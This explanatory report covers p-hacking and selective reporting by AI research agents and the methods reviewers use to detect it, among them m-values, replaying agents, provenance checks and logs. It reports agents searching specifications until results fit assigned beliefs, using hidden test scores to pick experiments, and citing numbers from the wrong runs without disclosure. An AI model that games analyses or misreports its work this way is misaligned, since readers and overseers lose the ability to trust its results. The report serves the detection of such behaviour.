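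The evidence behind the two results is very different. If the scheme has no effect, the first agent's single test had a 1% chance of producing a result that strong. The second agent's 100 tests had a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99^100) if they were independent, and normally far more than a 1% chance even if they overlapped.

P-hacking and honest analysis can produce the same finished paper, so a reader cannot tell from the paper which one occurred. Economists call this an identification problem. A more capable reviewer model does not solve it, because the missing information is not in the text. Forking paths create the same problem, even when the agent ran only one regression.

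Agents are good at searching for significant results. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked them for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. The request invited a search, so we shouldn't expect the same rates from an agent with a narrower task.

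### Cues in the text

A reader still has a few cues, and the best known is a p-value just under 0.05. A researcher who adjusts an analysis a little at a time and stops once the result is significant tends to stop close to the threshold, so p-values from many such papers bunch just below it.

Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found significant bunching of test statistics near significance thresholds in initial submissions, so peer review cannot be the only cause. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review showed more bunching than those sent to referees. Referees, however, were more favourable to papers with significant results, and the review process as a whole had little effect on the distribution of test statistics.

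Bunching of p-values just below 0.05 is evidence about a large set of papers. In a single paper, a p-value in that range is only weak evidence of p-hacking, and its strength depends on how the author searched. Someone who tries independent analyses of pure noise and stops at the first significant one will get a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 one time in five. Someone who runs a hundred such analyses and reports the smallest p-value will get one in that range only about 1% of the time, because the smallest is typically around 0.007. An honest study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will produce a p-value in that range about 3% of the time, more often than the exhaustive search does. A p-value just below 0.05 therefore helps detect searches that stop at the first significant result, but AI agents have little reason to stop there.

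For the same reason, a lack of bunching does not show that researchers did little p-hacking. Simonsohn (2020), in *p-hacking fast and slow*, disputes an inference of this type. It came from a study that collected thousands of test results from economics journals and concluded that experiments were less p-hacked than other research designs.

Odd exclusions and unexplained measures are the other main cues. Miao and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, show two of the analyses that agents ran on a survey about immigration and the welfare state. The survey has six questions about welfare and five waves between 1985 and 2016. One analysis uses only the question about jobs and the last two waves. The other averages all six questions and uses only the 1985, 1996 and 2006 waves. A reader could fairly ask why the first drops five questions and why the second skips 1990 and 2016.

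The choice of measure may have an innocent explanation, such as missing data in some waves. Analysts also make different choices when they have no motive to. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses about the quality of a stock market on the same trading data. The agents differed substantially in which measures they used, such as trading volume in dollars or in shares. An unexplained measure shows that the author had a choice, which is true of nearly every paper. A reviewer has good reason to ask about it, but treating it as proof of p-hacking would raise many false alarms.

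### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues' experiment, published in July 2026, made the search visible. They chose four questions on which published research disagrees: the effects of immigration on public support for welfare programmes, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs, such as pro- and anti-immigration, and assigned one to each agent. Both sides used the same dataset and model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The researchers did not tell any agent to p-hack or reach a particular result.

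Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten specifications, each a complete set of analysis choices, and could see the results of all earlier rounds. After the last round, it picked one of its 100 specifications as its final report. With 20 runs per belief on each of the four questions, there were 160 final reports.

The two sides reached systematically different conclusions on all four questions. The immigration results could be compared with human ones, because 42 research teams with a known stance had analysed the same survey. Both the teams and the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points, and those of pro- and anti-immigration agents by 2.0 points, which Miao and colleagues give as 72% of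 the human gap.

The gap between the two sides' average Z-statistics was much larger for the agents (5.7) than for the human teams (0.6). A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction corresponds to p < 0.05. Someone comparing the agents' papers would therefore see two sides with apparently strong evidence.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey waves, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed by 0.8 points in the direction of their beliefs, so analysis choices alone can create a disagreement. The gap on the real data was two and a half times as large, so the agents probably also exploited real patterns there, such as differences in how measures of immigration relate to welfare attitudes.

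The logs show that belief affected the results in two ways. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but over the next nine rounds they explored different kinds of specification and the gap between their results widened steadily (exploration). The gap widened again when they chose what to report, because they favoured results that suited their beliefs (selection). Both effects contributed substantially on every question. Requiring agents to report the average of everything they tried would remove the selection but leave the exploration.

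The agents had plausible reasons at each step. Two of them saw almost the same negative relationship in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably confounded the relationship, and that it should next look at changes within countries. Many statisticians would agree with the second agent, and a paper containing only its later analysis would read as careful work.

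### What the reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues had a different agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, review the 160 final reports, and it passed 137 (86%) as free of any major methodological error. The pass rate did not differ significantly between the two sides on any question. Three people with PhD-level statistical training also judged each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%).

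The pass rates support only the claim that most of the analyses that produced opposing conclusions looked defensible one at a time. They don't measure the share of p-hacked papers that reviewers missed, because the reviewers were not looking for p-hacking. They received a summary of the specification, including details such as the outcome, sample, control variables and method. The printed examples contain no estimate or p-value. Reviewers were also instructed not to treat a different defensible choice as a fault, and another agent had already repaired errors in the statistical inference.

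Even that judgment is noisy. The human reviewers agreed only modestly with one another, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time.

### Beliefs, requests and pressure

The experiment required every agent to try 100 specifications and reminded it of its perspective before each round. People who ask an agent to analyse a dataset usually do neither, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use.

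Other studies found smaller effects from belief alone. In the largest of these, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, about red cards in football, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political views. They fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate but let it choose the variables, the statistical model and the method of inference. They told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and gave others either a milder or a stronger instruction to look for support.

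The instructions agents received affected how often they declared the hypothesis supported. The share that did so differed by 34 percentage points on the television data, and by 66 on the programming trial, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and those pressed hardest to find support.

Bertran and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit each run, with access to the full transcript. It excluded 21% to 23% of the runs in the neutral and belief-only groups, and 53% to 57% of the runs in which agents were told to seek support. Removing these runs reduced the differences in conclusions but did not eliminate them. Even with the full transcript, the auditor approved enough slanted analyses to leave a visible slant, and a reader of the finished paper has far less information.

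Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*. Miao and colleagues, summarising this study and another, report that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or merely directional framing produced modest shifts.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) is based on 20 runs of Claude Code and Codex on the same immigration question that Miao and colleagues used. An anti-immigration prompt changed which methods the agents chose but did not shift their overall estimates or verdicts. The paper places the weak point in interpretation, where an agent turns a set of estimates into a claim.

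These results may be compatible. Miao and colleagues' opposing agents also agreed in the first round, and diverged only as they kept searching while able to see their earlier results. If the continued search explains the divergence, its length matters more than the agents' beliefs, and agents that work on a problem for days would be more susceptible than those that run a few regressions. Nobody has tested this directly.

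### The m-value

If one paper cannot reveal a search, a reviewer with the data can at least find out what other analyses would have shown. The m-value puts a number on this. Call the dataset D, an analysis A and the result of running that analysis on the data T(D, A). Let Π be a probability distribution over defensible analyses, meaning how likely an analyst would be to choose each one. For a reported result t₀,

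m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] },

where A is a random draw from Π. The formula takes the share of analyses at least as far out as the reported result on its own side, and doubles it to allow for equally unusual results on the other side, as a two-sided p-value does.

Suppose a paper reports that tutoring raises exam marks by 6 points. Agents reanalyse the data in 500 defensible ways, and ten of these analyses give an estimate of 6 points or more. The upper tail is 10/500 = 0.02 and the lower tail is 0.98, so m, which is twice the smaller tail, is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If the paper had reported 3 points and 200 of the analyses gave at least that much, m would be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, although the paper's p-value could be 0.01 in both cases.

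If a reported analysis is a random draw from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of such reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate Π by sampling, using a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing beliefs and with no stated belief, log every specification, not only the final one, and discard those that fail a methodological review. The m-value then comes from a simple count. With 500 independent analyses, an estimate of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.012. The real uncertainty is larger because each agent builds on its own earlier attempts, so they calculate it by resampling whole runs.

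For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after the review. Each run cost about $1.68, so the whole set cost about $100. The same set can be used to check every paper that studies the same question with the same data.

In the reanalysis, the middle 95% of Z-statistics ranged from −5.3, a strongly significant negative effect, to 2.9, a significant positive one, so the data alone did not settle even the direction of the effect. The middle 95% of effect estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval. A reader who took one paper's confidence interval as the full uncertainty would greatly underestimate it.

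Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. Of these m-values, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% that random draws would give. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

### What a small m-value can mean

Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it is also consistent with people analysing data differently from Claude. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and a method missing from the reference set can easily give a result in the tails of that set's distribution. The teams also reported about 21 analyses each on average, whereas a team hiding all but its best result would report only one.

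The value of m depends heavily on the choice of Π. In the immigration data, analyses that measured the stock of immigrants leaned strongly towards a negative effect, while those that measured the flow of new arrivals leaned towards a positive one. Suppose that 1% of stock analyses and 20% of flow analyses give an estimate at least as large as a reported positive one. If agents use stocks 80% of the time, the upper tail is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048 and m is about 0.10. With stock analyses alone, m would be 0.02, and with flow analyses alone, 0.40. A reviewer could therefore find the same result suspicious, borderline or ordinary, depending on which measure they think the question calls for.

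Miao and colleagues checked how much the answer depended on the agent by rebuilding the set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two versions agreed on 93% of verdicts about whether a human analysis fell below 0.05, compared with about 77% expected by chance if both flagged 13.5% of analyses. This is reassuring about the choice of model, but less so about the prompt, which told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that such a prompt partly determines which analyses the agents try, and contrasts this with the freer instructions Bertran and colleagues gave their agents. About a third of the 1,120 analysis decisions recovered from the work of Bertran's agents fell outside a fixed list of categories, and in one case such a decision changed the conclusion.

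The m-value measures how unusual a result is among the analyses people or agents would run. A deeper objection is that the correct result will be unusual if most of those analyses share a mistake. Suppose 196 of 200 analyses of whether a surgical technique saves lives ignore the fact that surgeons use it on the sickest patients. The four that adjust for this give a very different answer, so their m-values are tiny. A methodological review is supposed to remove the 196, but a lenient one would keep them.

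The m-value can also miss p-hacking altogether. In the immigration data, a team that kept trying specifications until it got a negative effect with Z = −2.5 would have a p-value of about 0.01. The m-value would not flag this result, because it falls well inside the range from −5.3 to 2.9. When defensible analyses vary this much, a team can search for a significant result and find one far from the tails.

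Multiverse analysis is the general practice of running many defensible analyses side by side. A blog post on the method asks, "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) observes that this question becomes more important when an agent can produce such an analysis on request. A reviewer can reasonably conclude from a small m-value that the paper needs to justify its unusual choices, but the m-value is poor grounds for rejecting the paper.

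### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues ask whether a particular agent would have chosen the same analysis if the results had looked worse, which is the question Gelman and Loken raised about forking paths. The question has no practical answer for a human researcher, but an agent can start again from the same prompt with no memory of its earlier run.

Their method runs the agent repeatedly on random subsamples of the data. It also runs the code for the original analysis on each subsample, to see whether the p-value is as favourable as the one reported. The selection multiplier, λ, is the agent's rate of choosing that analysis when it gives such a p-value, divided by its overall rate of choosing it. By Bayes' rule, if there is no effect and the agent chose this analysis, the chance of a p-value this small is λ times the reported p-value.

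Suppose the agent chooses the analysis in 30% of all replays, but in 60% of the replays where that analysis looks favourable. Then λ = 60/30 = 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not it looks favourable, λ = 1 and the p-value doesn't change. This avoids the main weakness of the m-value, which penalises unusual choices even when they are principled.

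In simulations, the correction brought false-positive rates close to the nominal 5%. On real data, the agents varied in how much the results influenced which analysis they reported. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement in a paper that it did not search is therefore poor evidence. Some agents also corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

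To replay the agent, a reviewer needs the data, the original prompt, the same version of the agent and the budget for many runs. Replaying also works only if nobody changed the prompt after seeing results. If a person ran the agent fifty times and kept the best paper, replaying it would correct for the agent's selection but not for the person's.

### Preregistration

In preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan with their hypotheses, outcome measures, exclusions and analyses before they collect the data. A reader can then compare the paper with the plan and see whether a switched outcome or new exclusion contradicts it. Reviewer models are fairly good at finding contradictions, so the plan helps them catch flaws they couldn't detect from the paper alone.

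A detailed specification also leaves less room for forking paths. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. But Gunsilius and colleagues note that an agent that must follow a complete plan cannot respond to what it finds in the data, and that ability is much of the reason for using an agent.

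The protection of preregistration depends on the researcher committing to a plan before the data exist, but much of what agents analyse is already public. At under two dollars a run, an agent could try a hundred specifications and then register the best one as its plan. Even a plan registered before any analysis may not be independent of the data, because the model may have read about the results in training. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings on football referees instead of analysing the dataset.

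The problem is especially difficult when researchers use a language model to measure something, for example to label thousands of texts before testing a hypothesis on the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Model Hacking* that the outputs vary significantly with how researchers set up the model. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis. Anyone who reruns the final prompt will get similar labels, so the result looks reproducible. Ordinary preregistration helps little, because the researcher can try different setups before registering.

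Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a study for a model that has not been released yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models qualify. The registered test uses the first qualifying model released afterwards. The researcher cannot tune a prompt to an unreleased model, and a prompt that skews one model's results often fails to skew the next model's.

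To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the correct answer was none. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day should have had fewer calories half the time. Across 20 models and 11 ways of setting up the task, the false result failed to carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered an experiment of their own. Seven setups had produced a false result on the earlier model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model released afterwards.

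For the food diaries, a setup counted as a successful hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and would then miss it on a second attempt about 69% of the time. Much of the 72.7% could therefore be lucky results that did not repeat. Removing lucky results is part of what a confirmatory test should do, but it is weaker evidence that the method defeats deliberate manipulation. Roughly a quarter of the false results did carry over, so passing the test lowers the odds of p-hacking without ruling it out.

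The approach works only where the measurements can be repeated with a new model. An agent that analyses an old survey has no equivalent option unless someone collects new data or has withheld part of the existing data from the agent.

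## What reviewers gain from code and logs

If an agent runs a hundred regressions and reports one, the paper may look flawless, but a complete log lists the other 99. With the log, a reviewer model can check for such a search rather than guess, but only if the log includes the other runs and the model finds them.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the 2025 study that likened post-hoc selection to p-hacking, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah first looked for flaws in the work of two AI research systems. They then tested whether a reviewer model could find such flaws with and without the code and logs.

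### Two AI scientists and an invented task

The systems were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which both take a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. Luo and colleagues invented a classification task and gave it to both systems. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a fixed rule determines its label. Because the task was new, no model could have seen the answers in training, and the researchers controlled exactly how difficult and noisy the data were.

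Researchers checked two AI research systems for four faults, starting with a poor choice of benchmark. Each system could choose from 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and picked from the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest level 47% of the time when the researchers supplied reference scores to beat, compared with 18% when they didn't.

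To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a properly tested method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system leaked test data as the researchers defined it, but The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had tested its method on a subset of the data or on new data it had generated, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. The perfect scores revealed the problem only because the researchers knew the highest score to expect, which a reviewer of ordinary research would not know.

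To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally good measures of accuracy and arranged the noise so that one came out lower. A system that reported only the higher one would be cherry-picking. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the measures, even when that meant reporting the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used some other measure. The researchers call these choices unexplained and found no evidence of intentional misuse.

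The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. The researchers took five experiments from the logs of each of 20 projects and arranged them so that the one with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They ran each system's own selection step to choose the most promising experiment. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on validation data became the worst on test data, and ran the selection step again. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choice both times.

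| Experiment chosen, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores. The selection step should not have been able to see those scores at all, even though the reversal was extreme and a sensible researcher might well hesitate over an experiment that did well in validation and then failed its test. The trials don't measure how much the systems' published accuracy figures were inflated, which would depend on how many experiments the systems compared and how much the scores varied.

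These faults were also hard for people to find, taking "a lot of sleuthing to track down", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which covered a conference talk by Shah. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already carry warnings that people must oversee every stage.

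### The same reviewer with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was too rare, they planted it. To plant data leakage, for example, they edited a project's code so that the training set included the test set, and changed the logs to match.

The reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each project for one named fault at a time, using a prompt with rules for detecting that fault. It received the task description and the paper in one condition, and the code and logs as well in the other.

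| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with code and logs | False-alarm rate, paper alone | False-alarm rate, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |

In the 2025 version of the study, the reviewer's overall accuracy rose from 51.4% with the papers alone to 74.0% when it also had the code and logs. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would have given 50%, and the papers alone were almost no help in detecting it.

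For post-hoc selection, access to the record doubled the detection rate and left the false alarm rate almost unchanged. Suppose 20 of 100 papers have this fault. With the paper alone, the reviewer would approve about 74 papers, of which 14 (18%) would have the fault, hardly better than the 20% it would get by approving everything. With the record, it would approve 65, of which about seven (10%) would have the fault. The reviewer would still be a poor filter, because it would approve a third of the faulty papers and reject more than a quarter of the sound ones.

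The gain for data leakage calls for more caution. The leaks were planted by editing code and logs, so many of the papers may have contained no trace of them, and the reviewer had been told to look for exactly this fault. Leaks that arise naturally can also be spread over several files. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model even in 2025, and current models can read code and logs far better. A better model would probably detect more flaws when given the code and logs, but it could do little to detect post-hoc selection from the paper alone, because the paper lacks the evidence.

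Code and logs also make some faults easier to find than others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises an experiment in which automated verifiers with access to execution logs caught nearly all planted execution failures, such as runs that had not worked, but fewer mismatches between the paper and the code. A failed run often leaves an error message in one place, but a reviewer has to understand both the paper and the code to find a mismatch.

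### Real numbers from the wrong run

Even checking a paper's numbers against the files is harder than it looks. In an October 2026 study that re-examined the papers from *Into the Unknown*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They then set aside the numbers that were settings rather than results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result the paper described and 53 did not.

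The agent's files did contain 47 of those 53, but as values for something else. One paper gave an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the files contained that value only as a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. A third reported an overhead of 1.57, but that figure appeared in the files only as the number of seconds a step took.

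The remaining six numbers were not in the files. Some seemed to be quoted from earlier literature or calculated during writing and never saved, so even these six were not clearly fabricated.

The obvious automated test searches the files for each number in the paper and accepts those it finds. This test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files. It can also accept wrong numbers by coincidence, because an agent can leave behind thousands of results, settings and timings. In one agent's files, the value 0.1000 occurred 24 times. When the researchers slightly altered numbers so that they were certain to be wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something.

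### Checking where a number came from

A provenance check tests whether a number came from the result that the paper attributes it to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that uses fixed rules and no language model.

The program takes each number in the paper together with its context, which is the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then searches the result files that the agent's programs wrote. It ignores the agent's notes and code, since a number in an agent's own prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it. For every stored value that rounds to the number in the paper, the program compares the words in the value's label and file path with the words in the paper:

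score = shared words / (√(distinct words in either) × √(words in the paper's context)).

Suppose the paper's context has four relevant words and the file's label has three, two of which are shared. There are then five distinct words, and the score is 2 / (√5 × √4) ≈ 0.45. Dividing by the number of distinct words keeps a long, generic label from matching everything.

The program then repeats the search for ten nearby decoys. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files held 0.87487 under a label containing "entropy" and "bits". That match scored 0.38 and passed. The best match for the 0.1000 that occurred 24 times was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11 and failed.

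The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those certifications (92%) were correct, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%. The researchers fixed its main settings before they labelled any numbers, so they had not tuned it to the answers. But on papers held back for a final test, it certified only about a third of the supported numbers. It often missed a supported number because the sentence reported several results or because another file entry happened to match better.

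A missing certification is weak evidence of a flaw. A reviewer who flagged every uncertified number would catch 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers but also wrongly flag 80 of the 158 supported ones. On the held-back papers, an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers were supported.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and candidate matches that the human labellers had seen. The model recognised 95% of the supported numbers, more than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, where the program accepted seven. All 19 were real values from the wrong source. On data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were supported. An editor could reasonably accept the numbers that pass both checks and use the model's verdicts to decide which of the rest to examine first.

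Checking every number can also change how trustworthy a whole paper looks. GPT-6 Astra, the judge in *Into the Unknown*, rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers and only 14% in Opus 5.5's. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper were about tracing numbers, so it may have checked only the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm it.

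Access to the files does not guarantee agreement between reviewers either. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions with the official instructions and passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra, reversing seven of the official failures and one of the official passes. Each model's grades were highly consistent when it regraded a submission, so averaging repeated gradings would not remove the disagreement. The researchers did not settle the disputed items by hand, which would be necessary to tell which model was too strict or too lenient.

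### Counting the analyses and correcting for them

Reviewers can also use a complete log to correct a p-hacked result, because it records the number of tests run, which the Bonferroni correction requires and the paper omits.

Suppose a paper reports that a training scheme raises wages, with p = 0.01, and the log shows that the agent ran 40 regressions before choosing this one. The corrected threshold is 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, so the result is no longer significant. A p-value of 0.0004 would still be significant. The reviewer can make this correction without the original data or a reanalysis, both of which the m-value requires.

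If the user had run the agent five times, with 40 regressions in each session, and kept only the session with the best result, the right count would be 200 regressions. The threshold would drop to 0.00025, and a p-value of 0.0004 would fail as well. The log of that one session would still look complete, so a reviewer needs a record of every session, preferably kept by someone with no stake in the paper's acceptance.

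Deciding which tests to count also takes judgment. A run that crashed before producing an estimate should not count, because it gave the agent nothing to select from. Thirty versions of a regression that differ only slightly are closer to one test than to thirty. If reviewers count all thirty, the Bonferroni correction still limits false positives but is too strict and may miss a real effect. The correction also cannot account for forking paths, because the log lists only the tests the agent ran, not those it would have run on other data.

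When a paper reports a machine-learning score, a reviewer can use the log to find the discarded variants and then have the selected variant scored on fresh test data. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, transcripts showed that the agents knew they were reporting the best of many near-identical runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection beyond what the task's rules allowed.

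### Agents that rerun published work

An agent can also rerun the code instead of reading the record, and this has become much more practical. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results from the released code, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. Reproducing results without the released code was much harder. No agent succeeded on PRBench, a 2026 test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers from start to finish, though all the agents tested were older than today's leading models.

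Rerunning calculations already turns up problems in published papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises another study in which an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

A larger audit covered all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. An American research-auditing company ran it with AI agents in July, according to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Ninety-two papers made at least five claims that the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of these papers, and at least 80% in eight.

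The claim in the article's opening that the other 58 papers could not be reproduced is too strong. Some of their claims may have held up, but not enough to pass 40%. Many failures had ordinary causes, such as missing files or software libraries that had changed after the work was done. Four papers depended on models that providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments, whether or not the results were correct.

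Other discrepancies were harder to excuse. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%, about eight times as high. Another paper had a table of results from a particular judge model, but its released code contained neither that judge nor any program that could have produced the table. Someone who read only the papers could not have found either problem.

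Rerunning code is most useful for catching misreported numbers and least useful for detecting faulty inference. A rerun can also succeed when the result is invalid, since code with leaked test data gives the same inflated score every time.

### Missing records, large records and the wrong question

Many systems do not release the records that these checks require. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer with code alone can look for leakage but can't count the experiments that the agent tried and dropped. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code with AI-generated papers. They also warn that their method may miss misconduct that the logs don't record.

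Even when records are complete, they can be too large to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not run their program on 33 of the 135 submissions: 16 exceeded their system's 10-gigabyte storage limit, 15 took too long to process and two failed. They also left the largest submissions out of the regrading by Claude Opus 5.5, which graded 26 of the 30 only once because of the cost. Rerunning the longest and most complicated projects could cost as much as the original research. These projects are therefore the least likely to get a full check, although they give an agent the most opportunities to select results.

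Some code runs correctly but doesn't test the paper's claim. Suppose a paper is about whether a learned model can predict a material's strength, but the agent replaced the model with a table of known answers when training failed. The program would finish without errors, the log would be complete, and the paper would pass a provenance check, which tests only whether the experiment produced the reported numbers. A reviewer has to compare the code with the claim to find the problem.

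That comparison is difficult when the claim itself is vague. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had two models each read 81 pieces of defective scientific code eight times, with a written description of what the code should do. Seven defects went undetected in all 16 readings under one test condition, and 19 did under the other. Two raters judged that for most of these, the description did not determine what the correct code would be. Some of the "defects" may not be errors, because a separate expert audit found that the benchmark's tests sometimes reject correct solutions. A more exact description might help in such cases, but more readings would not.

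A generator model could make much of this checking easier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents a Google research prototype that builds a chain of evidence into each paper as it writes, with an automated audit of the finished work. Linking results to their sources in these ways would make a misplaced number much easier to find, but an agent could still run an experiment fifty times and report only the best run, with every number fully documented.

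Until most papers include links like these, reviewers will often be unable to confirm a claim. The original run may not have been saved, a file may be too large to open, or a label may be too vague to match. Such a claim should go to a person or back to the agent for better evidence. An editor who needs assurance before publication can reasonably hold the paper in the meantime, but an unconfirmed claim is not grounds for accusing anyone of fabrication.

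## Comparing AI reviewers with human reviewers and with each other

Whether a journal should use a reviewer model that misses many flaws depends partly on who would otherwise review its submissions. Human reviewers also miss most of the errors that researchers plant in papers, and they often disagree with one another.

### How many errors people find

The common estimate that reviewers find between a quarter and a third of planted errors comes from trials at the BMJ, a medical journal. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported adding eight weaknesses to a paper and sending it to the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two (25%). Schroter, Black and colleagues reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). Reviewers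 found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine (29% to 33%), and training made little difference.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a much worse result from another experiment, at a major machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. That flaw may have been unusually hard to find.

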